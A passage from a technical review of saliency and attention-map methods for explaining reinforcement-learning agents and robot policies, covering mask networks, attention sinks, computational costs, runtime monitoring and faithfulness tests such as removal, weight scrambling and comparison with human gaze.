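Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Reward Consistency for Interpretable Feature Discovery in Reinforcement Learning*, object to matching actions at all. They argue that an agent learns to obtain reward and that its actions are only a means to that. A car may avoid a collision equally well by steering left by 0.12 or by 0.15, but a mask that has to reproduce the exact number may keep details that don't affect the outcome. An agent may also move right either to catch one ball or to avoid another, and matching that action would give the same explanation for two different tasks.

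Their remedy is to compare rewards. If a is the action on the full image, ã the action on the masked image and R the reward function, the mask network receives a reward of its own:

r̃ = −(R(s, a) − R(s, ã))²

The value of r̃ is highest, at zero, when both actions earn the same reward. The mask network learns to maximise r̃ minus a size penalty like SSINet's. The environment computes R without providing derivatives, so gradients cannot pass from the reward back to the mask network. Yang and colleagues therefore train the mask network by reinforcement learning too, and reset the simulator after every step so that both actions start from the same situation.

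In Duckietown, action matching highlighted the left white line, the yellow center line and the right white line. Reward matching highlighted almost only the right white line. Yang and colleagues then removed the lines from the simulator one at a time. The policy's return hardly changed without the yellow line, fell slightly without the left line and fell sharply without the right one. They also trained a new policy on roads without a yellow line, and action matching still highlighted the yellow line for it. They conclude that action matching produces redundant highlights.

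Yang and colleagues' results could also mean that the yellow line helps determine the exact steering angle, even though it hardly affects the return. Action matching reproduced the policy's actions less closely when the line was missing, and more closely when they added two extra yellow lines. A policy that never encountered a yellow line in training can still react to one. They accept that action matching helps people predict what an agent will do, and suggest using both methods.

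Action matching seems safer than reward matching for finding spurious signals. Reward matching would not highlight a signal that changes the agent's actions but not its reward during training, even though that signal may change both elsewhere. Single-step rewards can also be uninformative. At most steps in Pong, the reward is 0 whatever the agent does, so almost any mask would satisfy reward matching. Yang and colleagues offer a version that sums rewards over several steps. With ten steps, the highlight in Duckietown moved further ahead along the lines.

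### Sufficient for the action, but not necessarily used

Both kinds of mask identify inputs that are sufficient for some result. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) gives a strict definition for image classifiers. A set of pixels is a sufficient explanation if it contains no redundant pixels and the classification stays the same when a mask covers everything else. An image can have several such sets, and the classifier may have used all of them.

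Consider an agent that plays a version of Pong in which it sets its paddle's speed, from −1 (fast down) to +1 (fast up). Let b be +1 if the ball is above the agent's paddle and −1 if it is below, and let p describe the opponent's paddle in the same way. Masking either object sets its number to 0. The policy computes

speed = tanh(3b + 4p)

where tanh is a function that squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. Suppose both objects are above the agent's paddle.

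| What the mask keeps | 3b + 4p | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| Ball and opponent's paddle | 7 | 1.000 |
| Ball only | 3 | 0.995 |
| Opponent's paddle only | 4 | 0.999 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |

A mask showing only the ball and a mask showing only the opponent's paddle each preserve the action almost exactly. If each object kept adds 0.01 to the loss, the loss is 0.02 for a mask that keeps both and about 0.01 for a mask that keeps only one. The losses of the two single-object masks differ by only about 0.00001, so chance in training could determine which one a person sees.

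Suppose the mask network highlights only the ball. The highlight looks sensible, but the policy gives more weight to the opponent's paddle. If the opponent moves the wrong way, so that b is +1 and p is −1, the weighted sum is −1 and the agent moves away from the ball at a speed of 0.76. If the opponent's paddle followed the ball in every training frame, nothing in training would have pushed the mask network to highlight both. Spurious signals create this situation because, by definition, they agree with a legitimate signal in training.

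Such alternatives are common among image classifiers. *From Heatmaps to Structural Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021) describes dividing each of 5,000 photographs into a 7 by 7 grid of patches and searching for the smallest sets of patches that kept at least 90% of the classifier's confidence. About 30% of the photographs had more than one such set, even though two sets could share at most one patch. The share may differ for agents, but game screens and camera images often contain the same information in more than one place.

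Pixels outside a sufficient set can also change the result. *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (2025) gives an example in which a small set of pixels is enough for the label "ladybug". Adding 20 more pixels from the same photograph changes the label to a kind of newt, but the full photograph is labelled "ladybug" again. The paper therefore also defines complete explanations, which are both sufficient and necessary.

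The shape of a learned mask can also carry coded information, as in the experiments of Jethani and colleagues. SSINet is safer because a frozen policy cannot learn to use such a code. But the decoder learns whatever mask makes the frozen policy repeat its action, and the policy may react to the edges of blacked-out areas, which are new shapes in the image. Blacking out also does not change pixels that are already black, so a dark object on a bright background can remain visible to the policy even when the highlight leaves it unmarked.

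### Reading attention maps from large transformers

Many current robots run on vision-language-action models, which are first trained on images and text and then trained further to output movements. These models work on tokens, which are lists of numbers representing patches of the camera images, pieces of the instruction and the movements the model is about to produce. *ActGaze* (2026) adds a trained highlight to such a model, a "gaze head" that distributes a total weight of one over the patches from all the cameras. Most researchers, however, use the attention weights the model already has.

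To draw a single map, a researcher has to select or combine many sets of these weights. *Beyond the Sink Interpretation* (Zheng, Lin and colleagues, 2026) examines a version of the robot model π0.5 in which the part that produces movements has 18 layers. This part plans 50 movements at once, starting from random noise and refining them in ten steps. One plan therefore involves 18 × 50 × 10 = 9,000 sets of attention weights, and more when counting the several heads in each layer.

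The simplest method uses attention weights from one layer, as in *ATA* (2026), which takes the weights that the last token in the sequence gives to the image patches and averages them over the heads. *Vision-Language-Action or World-Action?* (2026) averages over heads, layers, movements and refinement steps. It then subtracts the mean map of 100 reference images from 20 tasks and keeps only the areas brighter than that mean. This removes spots that are bright in every image, but it would also hide a real dependence on something that is always in the same place, such as a fixed marker on the table.

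A third way follows attention through the layers. Image information may reach a movement indirectly, through a token that collected it in an earlier layer. If a movement gives that token a weight of 0.5, and the token had given a patch a weight of 0.4, the route contributes 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. Multiplying the tables of weights for all the layers adds up every such route. *Look Where It Matters* (2026) does this for a robot policy with 18 layers:

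M = M₁₈ · M₁₇ · … · M₁, with Mₗ = rescale(I + Aₗ)

Aₗ is the table of weights in layer l, averaged over heads and over three of the refinement steps. I is the identity matrix, as in the path count of Horsch and colleagues, and the rescaling makes every row sum to one. Because the weights are soft, almost no route has a weight of exactly zero. The method also treats all heads equally and leaves out the values.

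Agents that operate a computer screen show how much the choice of heads matters. Zhou, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *GUI-AIMA*, built a model that finds the place to click from its attention to patches of the screenshot. They add one token after the instruction and combine its maps from all layers l and heads h:

map = Σ w(l, h) · A(l, h)

A head gets a larger weight w if, in that head, the instruction words whose internal representations are most similar to the image's attend more to the screenshot. On a test with high-resolution screens, this version found the right element 43.39% of the time, against 37.51% for one that simply combined the maps of all the words. *GUI-Actor* (2025) adds a separate attention layer for the same purpose.

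In these models, the map largely determines where the agent clicks, so it reliably shows the location but not why the agent chose it. An agent told to cancel an order might highlight the right button because of its label, its colour or its usual position, and the map would be the same in each case.

Researchers nevertheless draw broad conclusions from attention maps. *VLA-Trace* (2026) reports that the patches with the most attention in two robot models overlap with the robot and the objects it handles. In a two-part task, attention moved from the stove to the moka pot when the robot did. *WorldGuide* (2026) goes further and says the dark backgrounds in its maps demonstrate that the model is immune to visual distractors. The overlap shows that the maps are plausible, but establishing immunity would require adding distractors and observing what the robot does.

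### Tokens that collect attention

The brightest cells in a transformer's attention map may have little to do with the scene. In *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks*, Larchenko, Zarin and colleagues (2026) plotted attention maps to find out why their robot policy failed, and found the maps nearly useless. The same few cells were bright in all three cameras and in every frame. The 12 brightest received 31.9% of all the attention to images.

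They traced this to the vectors that encode each patch's position. A few of these vectors were far longer than normal, including one with a length of 313 against an average of 22. The model gave these patches the attention it didn't need elsewhere, much as BERT does with the markers between passages. Researchers call such tokens attention sinks.

Larchenko and colleagues added registers, which are extra tokens that belong to no part of the image and can absorb spare attention. The model did not use them at first. Partway through training, they copied the unusual position numbers into the registers and gave the affected patches the average of their neighbours' numbers. Afterwards the maps followed the objects and the grippers. Larchenko and colleagues found this useful for debugging but have no evidence that it made the robot more successful. The new maps are easier to read, but they did not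 test whether the maps mark what determines the robot's movements.

*See What You Are Told* (Kang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) studied sinks in models that answer questions about images. These models do not act, but robot policies use similar networks. The sinks stayed in the same places whichever word the model was processing, and most lay in the background. When the researchers blocked attention from words to these patches, performance hardly changed. It dropped significantly when they blocked the same number of randomly chosen patches, which shows that a random patch can matter more than one of the brightest in an attention map.

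Sinks can be recognised without looking at the picture, because a few of their internal numbers are extremely large. Kang and colleagues use this to choose heads. They discard heads that give the image less than 0.2 of their attention, then keep those of the rest that direct most of their image attention to non-sink patches. The maps of these heads tend to show the object in question. Sinks still seem to have a function. When Kang and colleagues moved attention from sinks to other patches in every head, the model could no longer answer at all, but doing so only in the selected heads improved its answers.

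A sink is a token that receives a lot of attention but carries little information, so high attention alone does not identify one. *VLA Knows Its Limits* (2026) reported that the first and last movements in a robot's plan attract a lot of attention from the others, and called them sinks. Zheng and colleagues tested this in π0.5. When they replaced the content of those two tokens with content from another situation, the success rate fell by 3 to 7 percentage points, so the tokens did carry some information. The same change to two tokens in between lowered it by 28 points. The token that marks the start of the input looked more like a sink, with high attention and a small value, but setting its value to zero still affected the robot, raising the success rate by 13.2 points in one run and 6.0 in another. Zheng and colleagues conclude that only an intervention can establish a token's function.

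### Bright on the right object while the arm goes elsewhere

A map free of sinks can still give false reassurance. In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) asked π0.5 to pick up objects that they had swapped with other objects in the scene. They measured the attention from the words naming an object to each image patch. This attention followed the object to its new place, where it was 6.4 times the average for the image. But the arm usually went to where the object had been during training, and it reached the moved object in only 29 of 200 attempts.

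The instruction can influence the movement in two ways. Image tokens can take in the object's name and pass on its location, or the movement tokens can read the instruction directly. Zhang and colleagues blocked each route separately. The robot never reached the moved object when the route through the image was blocked. Blocking the direct route raised its successes from 29 to 64, so that route had evidently been pulling the arm towards the old location.

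Blocking the shortcut through the words more than doubled the number of successes, but the movement tokens' attention to the moved object hardly changed. Two policies that behave very differently can produce almost the same highlight, because the map covers only the image. A person who checked whether the robot attended to the right object would have found that it did. The robot's behaviour would not have revealed the problem either if the objects had been in their original places, since both routes then lead to the same spot.

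## What a highlight costs

An attention layer provides a highlight without an extra pass, while a perturbation method needs hundreds of passes for each frame, which adds up to a large difference over a whole episode.

### Counting the passes

Greydanus and colleagues make one altered frame for each location (i, j) they score:

Φ(Iₜ, i, j) = Iₜ ⊙ (1 − M(i, j)) + A(Iₜ) ⊙ M(i, j)

Iₜ is the current frame and A(Iₜ) is a blurred copy of it. M(i, j) is a mask with values between 0 and 1 that are highest at (i, j) and fade over a few pixels, and ⊙ multiplies two images pixel by pixel. The result is blurry around (i, j) and almost unchanged elsewhere. The policy then runs on the altered frame, and the score of the location is

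S(t, i, j) = ½ ‖π(I₁, …, Iₜ) − π(I₁, …, Φ(Iₜ, i, j))‖²

where π stands for the list of action scores, before the network turns them into probabilities. If blurring the ball changes one action score by 0.6, another by −0.2 and the rest not at all, the ball's location scores ½ (0.36 + 0.04) = 0.2. The same passes also yield the map for the value estimate, because one network produces both outputs.

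Scoring every fifth pixel in each direction on an 80 × 80 pixel frame takes 16 × 16 = 256 extra passes per map. Greydanus and colleagues made videos of 2,000-frame episodes, each of which takes 512,000 extra passes.

| Method | Extra computation per frame | For 2,000 frames |
|---|---|---|
| Attention layer | None | None |
| Mask network | 1 run of the mask network | 2,000 runs |
| Gradient | 1 backward pass | 2,000 backward passes |
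| Gradient, averaged over 20 noisy copies | 20 forward and 20 backward passes | 40,000 of each |
| Perturbation, every fifth pixel | 256 forward passes | 512,000 forward passes |
| Perturbation, every pixel | 6,400 forward passes | 12.8 million forward passes |

A single gradient map is often noisy, so Beylier and colleagues add random noise to 20 copies of the input and average the gradients, which takes about 20 times as much computation. Greydanus and colleagues accept that gradients are efficient to compute, but found the resulting maps poor. A gradient can reflect a change in the pixels that no real frame would contain, whereas blurring the ball makes its position less certain.

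The figure for the mask network excludes training, which must be repeated for every new policy. *Self-Supervised Discovering of Interpretable Features for Reinforcement Learning* reports that, in return, the network produced sharper maps than either a gradient or a perturbation method.

### Measured running times

Huber, Limmer and André (2021), in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, timed the method of Greydanus and colleagues on frames of 84 by 84 pixels. They blurred one circle of the frame at a time, moving it by its own radius at each step. One map took 22.84 seconds with a radius of 1 pixel, 2.62 seconds with a radius of 3 and 0.31 seconds with a radius of 10, or roughly 3.3 milliseconds per altered frame. At that speed, a map that uses 256 altered frames takes about 0.8 seconds, and mapping every frame of a 2,000-frame episode takes 28 minutes.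 With a radius of 1, the episode would take almost 13 hours.

Saving time can make the maps worse. Huber and colleagues allowed at most three seconds per map so they could finish their experiments. The best setting they found for this method took 5.79 seconds and scored 3.08 on their combined measure of faithfulness. The best setting within the limit scored 0.94.

The gap is also large for robots. *Embodied Interpretability* (2026) applies a perturbation method to a vision-language-action model. Even with the altered images run in batches, one map took 5.18 seconds with 100 samples, compared with 0.079 seconds for a single run of the policy. By contrast, *Your Model Already Knows* (Park, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extracted an attention map from the robot model π0.5 in 0.8 milliseconds, while running the model itself took 243 milliseconds.

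### The price in task performance

An attention layer could still make the agent worse at its task. Mott and colleagues compared their agent with two agents without an attention bottleneck. Across 57 Atari games, their agent's median score was 407% of a human player's. Of those two, the agent without memory reached 284%, and the one with an LSTM reached 45%.

These medians make the attention agent look better than it was. The LSTM agent seems to have failed to learn many of the games, including Pong, where it scored 2% and the other two scored 118%. The agent without memory is the more useful comparison, and against it the attention agent did better on 26 games, worse on 26 and equally well on five.

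Some of the differences are very large. The attention agent scored 1,139% in Amidar, against 51% for the agent without memory, but it scored far lower than that agent in Chopper Command (12% against 5,885%), Battle Zone (2% against 152%) and Tennis (1% against 307%). Single results are unreliable, however. The attention agent scored 547% in Seaquest here, but only 28% in the experiment on where its queries come from. The other agents also had a deeper image-processing network, so attention was not the only difference. The bottleneck did not lower performance on average, but it might still lower performance on a particular task.

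Nikulin and colleagues provide a cleaner comparison because they added a module to an existing network and changed little else. Their main version, called Sparse, has 1,836,710 parameters (the numbers a network learns), about 9% more than the original. They trained each version five times per game and obtained these average scores:

| Game | Original | Sparse | Sparse with sum | Dense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
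| BeamRider | 6,949 | 6,634 | 3,356 | 866 |
| Breakout | 618 | 624 | 520 | 532 |
| Enduro | 3,808 | 5,094 | 1,917 | 2,114 |
| Ms. Pacman | 4,874 | 5,421 | 4,317 | 4,977 |
| Seaquest | 1,920 | 2,440 | 1,150 | 1,368 |
| Space Invaders | 3,867 | 9,359 | 1,847 | 1,549 |

Sparse scored slightly below the original in BeamRider and above it in the other five games. The scores varied a lot, and in Space Invaders the standard deviation for Sparse was larger than its average score. The results are therefore stronger evidence that the module does no harm than that it helps.

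Dense, the version with sharper maps, scored below the original in every game except Ms. Pacman. The sharpness may not be the direct cause, because Dense also includes the sum over the grid that made Sparse play worse. With the sum, Sparse scored lower than Dense in four of the six games. Dense has a much finer grid and did not reasonably fit into a graphics processor's memory without the sum, so saving that memory probably lowered its scores.

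Pham and Cangelosi obtained sharp maps without such a loss. Their agent's mean and median scores over 57 games were both slightly higher than the baseline's.

Tang and colleagues' agent has only 3,667 parameters, with 1,184 in the attention layer and 2,483 in the controller. It scored 914 on average in the racing game, while two earlier agents with 445,955 and 4,733,485 parameters scored 865 and 906. In the Doom game, it scored 1,125 and the largest agent scored 1,092.

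The agent has few parameters but still needs a lot of computation. It compares all 529 patches with each other, which gives about 280,000 attention weights per frame. Comparing the 9,216 pixels individually would give 85 million. Training also took a lot of computation, because the evolutionary algorithm tested 256 variants of the agent in 16 races each, or 4,096 races per round. The agent needed up to 1,000 rounds to reach the score at which the racing game counts as solved.

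### Costs that "free" leaves out

Nikulin and colleagues call their method "free-lunch saliency" because it doesn't lower the agent's score, but someone still has to design the attention layer and train the agent with it. Mott and colleagues chose their training settings by trying out combinations on six games, and the final agent still failed at one of them, Battle Zone. Pham and Cangelosi compared their agent with Mott's on only six games, partly because training Mott's agent takes so much computation.

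If a company adds an attention layer to an agent it already uses and retrains it, the maps describe the retrained agent, which may have learned to behave differently from the original. Gradient and perturbation methods can be applied to the original agent.

Low resolution is another drawback. Mott's agent has 540 weights per map for an image of 33,600 pixels, or one for every 62 pixels. Robot policies have the same problem. The map in *Look Where It Matters* has 16 by 16 cells, which a smoothing step enlarges to the size of the camera image, so the map looks more detailed than it is. Greydanus and colleagues also compute only 16 by 16 scores, but they could get a finer map of the same agent by running more passes. The resolution of an attention map, by contrast, is fixed when someone designs the network.

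In large transformers, the attention weights may not be available. *FlashAttention* (2022) introduced a fast way to compute attention without storing the full table of weights, which for 2,048 tokens would have about 4.2 million entries per head in every layer. It works through the table in small blocks that fit into the processor's fastest memory. It keeps a running maximum and a running total for each row so that it can apply the softmax correctly, and discards the individual weights. *SpecPrune-VLA* (2025), a method for speeding up robot policies, notes that techniques that need attention maps are therefore incompatible with FlashAttention.

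One solution is to return to ordinary attention code, which can add little running time. *SpecPrune-VLA* found ordinary code consistently faster for inputs below 2,048 tokens, or about four images, in a set-up that also discarded part of the input. *VisConf* (2026) tested a model that answers questions about images. Extracting the attention weights made almost no difference to the running time when the model produced 8 or 16 candidate answers per question, but increased it by 18% when the model produced 32.

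Another option is to use ordinary code only where it is needed. *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) does this where text attends to the image and keeps FlashAttention for the rest. Storing the weights for long outputs can take a lot of memory, according to the paper. Park and colleagues leave the fast code in place, save the inputs to one layer, and recompute only the weights between the robot's action and the image patches. Their map therefore takes 0.8 milliseconds, but they first had to find a suitable head by recording every head's attention over four episodes.

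The largest burden may be the time people spend looking at the maps. At five seconds per map, a 2,000-frame episode would take almost three hours. Mott's agent produces four maps per frame, so an episode of the same length would take about 11 hours. Watching the maps as a video is much faster, but brief events are easy to miss. Checking a small sample has the same problem. In one Breakout episode, Greydanus and colleagues saw the highlight for the value estimate move to the far left of the wall and stay there for about 70 frames. Someone who checked every hundredth frame could have missed it.

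An algorithm can choose the sample instead. Huber and colleagues used one that selects states that are important to the agent's strategy and differ from each other. When they ranked 28 settings of a perturbation method using ten Pac-Man states chosen this way, the ranking was almost the same as with 1,000 states (rank correlation of about 0.95). That is good enough for comparing settings, but a spurious signal that affects the agent only occasionally could easily be absent from the ten states.

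### Maps while the agent runs

Attention maps take so little compute that a program can examine one for every decision while the agent is working. Perturbation methods are too slow for this. *AEGIS* (2025), a paper on intelligent vehicles, calls the 256 passes per frame impractical for real-time use, and *Embodied Interpretability* recommends its own method for offline safety checks.

Park and colleagues use attention maps to keep a robot arm from hitting things. Their program treats the object with the most attention for its size as the robot's target. It treats all other objects as obstacles and corrects the arm's movements to avoid them. If no object clearly has the most attention for its size, it treats every object as an obstacle. The program runs 20 times a second. Most of the 49 milliseconds per step go into locating the objects and calculating a safe movement, so the map accounts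 for a negligible share of the computing time.

When obstacles moved, the robot collided with something in 27% of episodes, averaged over four groups of tasks. With a simpler program that located the obstacles only once, at the start, it did so in 71%. Much of this improvement must come from tracking the obstacles, which does not require attention maps. When the obstacles stood still, the simpler program had fewer collisions.

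The maps also gave early warning of failure. Park and colleagues recorded 80 episodes, of which 44 succeeded, and measured how much attention fell on the target object early in each one. In 93% of pairs of one successful and one failed episode, the successful one had more attention on the target.

With *OGAM*, a program can likewise track the attention on each object over time and compare the attention on the named target with that on its strongest competitor. The maps exist only when the policy runs, and a robot may carry out several planned movements between runs. Park's robot, for instance, plans eight at a time.

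Automatic monitoring means nobody has to look at thousands of maps, but someone must decide beforehand what the program should check. A program that checks for attention on the named object would probably have flagged nothing when Zhang and colleagues swapped the objects, because the attention was on the right object while the arm went to the wrong place. A program that adds up attention by object can also miss a spurious signal that belongs to no object, such as a patch of light on the table.

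## Checking a highlight by computation

A program can check a highlight without a person looking at it. It can alter the highlighted part of the image and measure how the agent's action changes, scramble the network's weights and test whether the highlight changes, or compare the highlight with recordings of where people looked. Only the first check directly tests whether the agent needs the highlighted part, and its result can still be misleading.

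### Removing and restoring the highlighted parts

In a removal test, a researcher covers the image step by step, starting with the highest-ranked parts, and reruns the policy after each step. A restoration test (usually called insertion) starts from a fully covered image and uncovers the highest-ranked parts first. If the highlight is faithful, the output should change quickly in the removal test and return to normal quickly in the restoration test.

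Both tests need a comparison with randomly chosen parts, because covering any part of an image may lower accuracy. *Decompose, Look, and Reason* (2026) describes a model that answers questions about images and uses attention to find the relevant regions. The model answered 83.8% of questions correctly with the whole image and 36.5% with the most attended regions masked. Masking the same number of random regions lowered the score only to 77.7%, so most of the drop came from losing the most attended regions in particular.

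Removal and restoration can disagree when the image contains the same information twice. Suppose the highlight marks only the ball for the Pong policy that can produce almost the same speed from either the ball or the opponent's paddle. Restoring only the ball brings back almost the full speed, so the highlight passes the restoration test. It fails the removal test because the speed hardly changes when only the ball is removed. Passing restoration but failing removal shows that something outside the highlight is enough to produce the action. A researcher who ran only the restoration test would have no reason to suspect that the policy can also use the opponent's paddle.

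### Altered images are unlike real ones

A policy learns from real frames, so its response to an altered frame may reflect the alteration rather than the missing information. In Pong, painting the ball black makes the frame look like a real one between points, so the new action may only show what the agent does when no ball is in play. Replacing the ball with random grey values could look like several balls, and blurring it leaves a smear that no real frame contains. These three methods could give the ball three different scores, and none is obviously the right one.

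Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2020) found in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* that the choice of alteration strongly affects such tests on image classifiers. They recommend running several versions of the test.

Some researchers make the alteration less disruptive. *GRAF-VLA* removes a patch's content inside the robot's vision network, just before the network adds the patch's position, so the number and layout of patches stay the same. *Embodied Interpretability* defines its score by replacing a patch's internal numbers with their average over the training data, since zeros may be unlike anything the network normally processes, but in practice it blurs the image. These measures help, but an image with a third of its patches missing is still unlike a normal input.

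Retraining removes the unfamiliarity. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Feature Importance Estimates*, deleted the highest-ranked pixels from a classifier's training images, retrained it and measured how much accuracy it lost. But the retrained network may rely on different inputs. If an agent uses the opponent's paddle, a new agent trained without the paddle can learn to follow the ball instead and play just as well. A highlight that faithfully marked the paddle for the first agent would then appear to be wrong.

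### A benchmark on four Atari games

Huber and colleagues carried out what they describe as the first computational comparison of the faithfulness of different saliency maps for agents. It appeared as a preprint in 2021 and in a journal in 2022. They trained agents of the type introduced by Mnih and colleagues on Pac-Man, Space Invaders, Frostbite and Breakout, and compared five perturbation methods:

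- Occlusion covers one square at a time with a single colour.
- Noise Sensitivity is their name for the method of Greydanus and colleagues, which blurs one circle at a time.
- RISE covers random parts of the image many times and averages the results.
- LIME covers random combinations of similar-looking regions and fits a simple linear model to the outputs.
- SARFA, from *Explain Your Move* (Puri, Verma and colleagues, 2020), gives a location a high score if altering it makes the chosen action less likely but leaves the balance among the other actions unchanged.

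They used only the restoration test, because perturbation methods make their maps by removing parts of the image and a removal test would be too similar. For each of 1,000 states per game, they covered the whole image and then uncovered 84 pixels at a time, about 1.2% of the image. The score is the area under the curve of the network's output, so a map scores well if the output rises early. They ran every test with a black cover and with a cover of random values.

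An action value reflects both how good the situation is and how good the action is, so Huber and colleagues measured two quantities separately. One was the value of the chosen action, as an indicator of the situation. The other was that action's advantage, which is its value minus the average over all actions. Suppose three actions have values of 10, 9 and 8, so the best one has an advantage of 1. If covering the score display lowers all three values by 4, the best action's value falls to 6, but its advantage is still 1 and the agent still chooses it.

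These are the average results for Pac-Man:

| Method | Value, black cover | Value, random cover | Advantage, black cover | Advantage, random cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion, black squares | 3.08 | 0.54 | 1.23 | −0.52 |
| Occlusion, grey squares | 0.32 | 2.98 | −0.13 | 0.44 |
| SARFA, black circles | 0.83 | 0.76 | 1.70 | −0.74 |
| SARFA, blurred circles | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.23 | 1.12 |
| Noise Sensitivity | 0.66 | 0.75 | 0.15 | −0.03 |
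| RISE | 1.01 | 1.10 | 0.21 | −0.01 |
| Random map | 0.53 | 0.85 | 0.06 | −0.22 |

Occlusion did best for the value and SARFA for the advantage, so explaining an agent's choice of action and explaining its estimate of value call for different methods. None of the SARFA maps that Huber and colleagues examined for Pac-Man marked the score display, whereas the other methods' maps often did. The display helps to predict future reward, but a player doesn't need it to choose a move. Someone who saw the display highlighted might suspect a flaw in how the agent chooses its actions, when the display may affect only the value estimate.

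The colour of the alteration mattered just as much. Occlusion with black squares scored far above a random map when the test also used black, but below the random map when the test used random values. The result was reversed with grey squares. Each map mainly shows how sensitive the agent is to one kind of alteration. Huber and colleagues had chosen the settings from 4,918 combinations partly to avoid this, but no method did well on all four measures.

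The other games did not always follow this pattern. In Breakout, LIME did best on most measures. In Frostbite and Space Invaders, a random map beat every method in the main comparison on the advantage with a random cover, although grey occlusion and blurred SARFA later did better.

The highest scores are a little suspicious. Huber and colleagues divided each action value by its value on the real frame, so every curve for the value ends at 1. An average of 3.08 means the network often gave partly black images a much higher value than the real frame. The method may have found pixels that matter, but it may also have found combinations that produce extreme outputs because they never occur in the game.

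### Scrambling the network's weights

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed a test that changes the image classifier rather than the image. They replaced the classifier's learned weights with random numbers, one layer at a time from the output backwards, and recomputed the map after each layer. This destroys what the classifier has learned, so a map that stays the same cannot depend on that learning.

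Plain gradient maps changed, but maps from guided backpropagation, a gradient method that drops negative signals during the backward pass, hardly did. The guided backpropagation maps look convincing because they trace the outlines of objects, much as a simple edge detector would, so a person judging by eye might well have preferred them.

Huber and colleagues applied the test to their agents and used three measures of similarity to compare the maps from before and after scrambling. They also compared each original map with an inverted copy of the new one, since swapping bright and dark leaves the pattern unchanged. Most methods passed, with the exception of Noise Sensitivity, whose maps depended little on the output layer even though that layer turns what the network has detected into action values.

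The cause lies in the formula, which adds up the changes in all the actions. Let Δh be the change that blurring one location causes in the last inner layer, and W the table of weights in the output layer. The outputs change by W·Δh, and the location's score is

S = ½ ‖W·Δh‖²

If the entries of W are independent random numbers with mean zero and variance σ², and there are n actions, the average score is ½ n σ² ‖Δh‖². Ranking locations by this average therefore depends only on how strongly blurring affects the inner layer. The change in a single action's output is a weighted sum of the entries of Δh, so its sign and size depend on the exact weights for that action.

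Huber and colleagues repaired the method by measuring only the effect on the action they wanted to explain. This made the method depend much more on the output layer, while using black circles instead of blurred ones made little difference. Some highlights from the original method may therefore mark regions that affect the network in general but not the chosen action. This could be true of the bright paddle in Pong, although Huber and colleagues did not test Pong, and Greydanus and colleagues used a different type of agent.

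The scrambling test can raise a false alarm. One of the three measures compares edges, and by that measure LIME's maps were very similar before and after scrambling. LIME divides a given frame into the same regions each time, so the edges in its maps stay in the same places however the scores change. A faithful map may also stay partly the same when only the output layer is random, because the earlier layers still detect the ball and the paddles.

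A map can pass the test and still mark the wrong inputs, because the test checks only whether the map depends on the learned weights. Huber and colleagues therefore used the test only to identify methods that do not work at all.

For attention maps, we know in advance what scrambling the output layer will do. In the agent of Nikulin and colleagues, the layers that choose the action come after the attention module, so scrambling them would make the agent play at random but leave the map for a given frame unchanged. The same is true of the final layer in Mott's agent if one replays a recorded game. An attention map shows what the agent passes on to later layers and cannot reflect what those layers do with it. A useful test would have to scramble the attention layer itself or the layers before it.

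Pham and Cangelosi ran a related experiment for another purpose. They took an agent trained on one game (Krull or Hero), ran it on the other, and found that its attention map still looked sensible. They conclude that the map remains reliable in unfamiliar situations. But the agent had never learned what matters in the second game, so the map may highlight anything that looks like an object. If so, a sensible map in the first game is also weaker evidence of which inputs the agent uses.

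### Comparing maps with human gaze

Nikulin and colleagues compared attention maps with Atari-HEAD, a dataset that records where people looked during 44 hours of play in 16 Atari games. They gave the recorded frames to their agents and measured how well each map matched the players' gaze.

One measure, normalised scanpath saliency, rescales the map to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. It then averages the map over the points where people looked:

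NSS = Σ f(i, j) · ŝ(i, j) / Σ f(i, j)

Here f(i, j) is the number of times people looked at a pixel and ŝ(i, j) is its rescaled brightness. A result of 1 means people looked at places one standard deviation brighter than average, and 0 means no relation between brightness and where people looked.

This measure can give a high score to a map just for being bright where people usually look. Shuffled AUC corrects for that by testing whether the map separates points where people looked in this frame from points where they looked in other frames. A perfect map scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5. A third measure, KL divergence, compares the map and the gaze as distributions over the screen.

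| Game | Sparse, NSS | Sparse, shuffled AUC | Dense, NSS | Dense, shuffled AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 0.51 | 0.53 | 1.39 | 0.70 |
| Enduro | 1.59 | 0.53 | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| Ms. Pacman | 0.63 | 0.52 | −0.14 | 0.61 |
| Seaquest | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| Space Invaders | 1.66 | 0.66 | −0.23 | 0.42 |

By the first measure, Sparse matched human gaze in Enduro better than any other agent tested, but by shuffled AUC it was barely better than chance. This is probably because players of a racing game mostly look at the same part of the screen, and the map was bright there in every frame. Nikulin and colleagues write that all the models did better than chance, but several results in the table are below it. They found no clear winner among five agents, including two based on earlier designs.

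Closer agreement with people did not mean better play either. In Seaquest, Dense matched human gaze much better than Sparse but got a lower score.

Guo and colleagues (2021) found a closer connection in *Machine versus Human Attention in Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, using perturbation maps. According to Beylier and colleagues, the maps became more similar to human gaze during training, and this was associated with better performance. A beginner probably learns to use the same objects as an expert because the game requires it, so a very low match with human gaze is a reason to look more closely at an agent.

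A good match with human gaze still shows only that the map is plausible, because the comparison does not test what the agent uses. Suppose one Pong agent follows the ball, another follows the opponent's paddle, and a faulty method marks the ball for both. Both maps would match human gaze equally well. A map that correctly showed an agent relying on a spurious signal would match poorly, because people have no reason to look at that signal. Choosing the method with the best match would therefore select against maps that reveal this problem.

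A poor match does not prove that something is wrong either, because people can notice things without looking straight at them and can remember what they saw a moment ago.

Plausible regions are often the ones a model needs, though. *GLIMPSE* (2025) applied removal and restoration tests to a model that answers questions about images. Removing the regions that people looked at left between 0.59 and 0.85 of the model's original confidence in its answer, depending on the setting, while removing the regions with the highest attention weights left between 0.72 and 0.90. Human gaze was thus a better guide to what the model needed than the model's own attention. Gaze is useful for a model that works as intended, but it cannot reveal when a model relies on regions that people would not look at.

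### Do attention weights explain the output?

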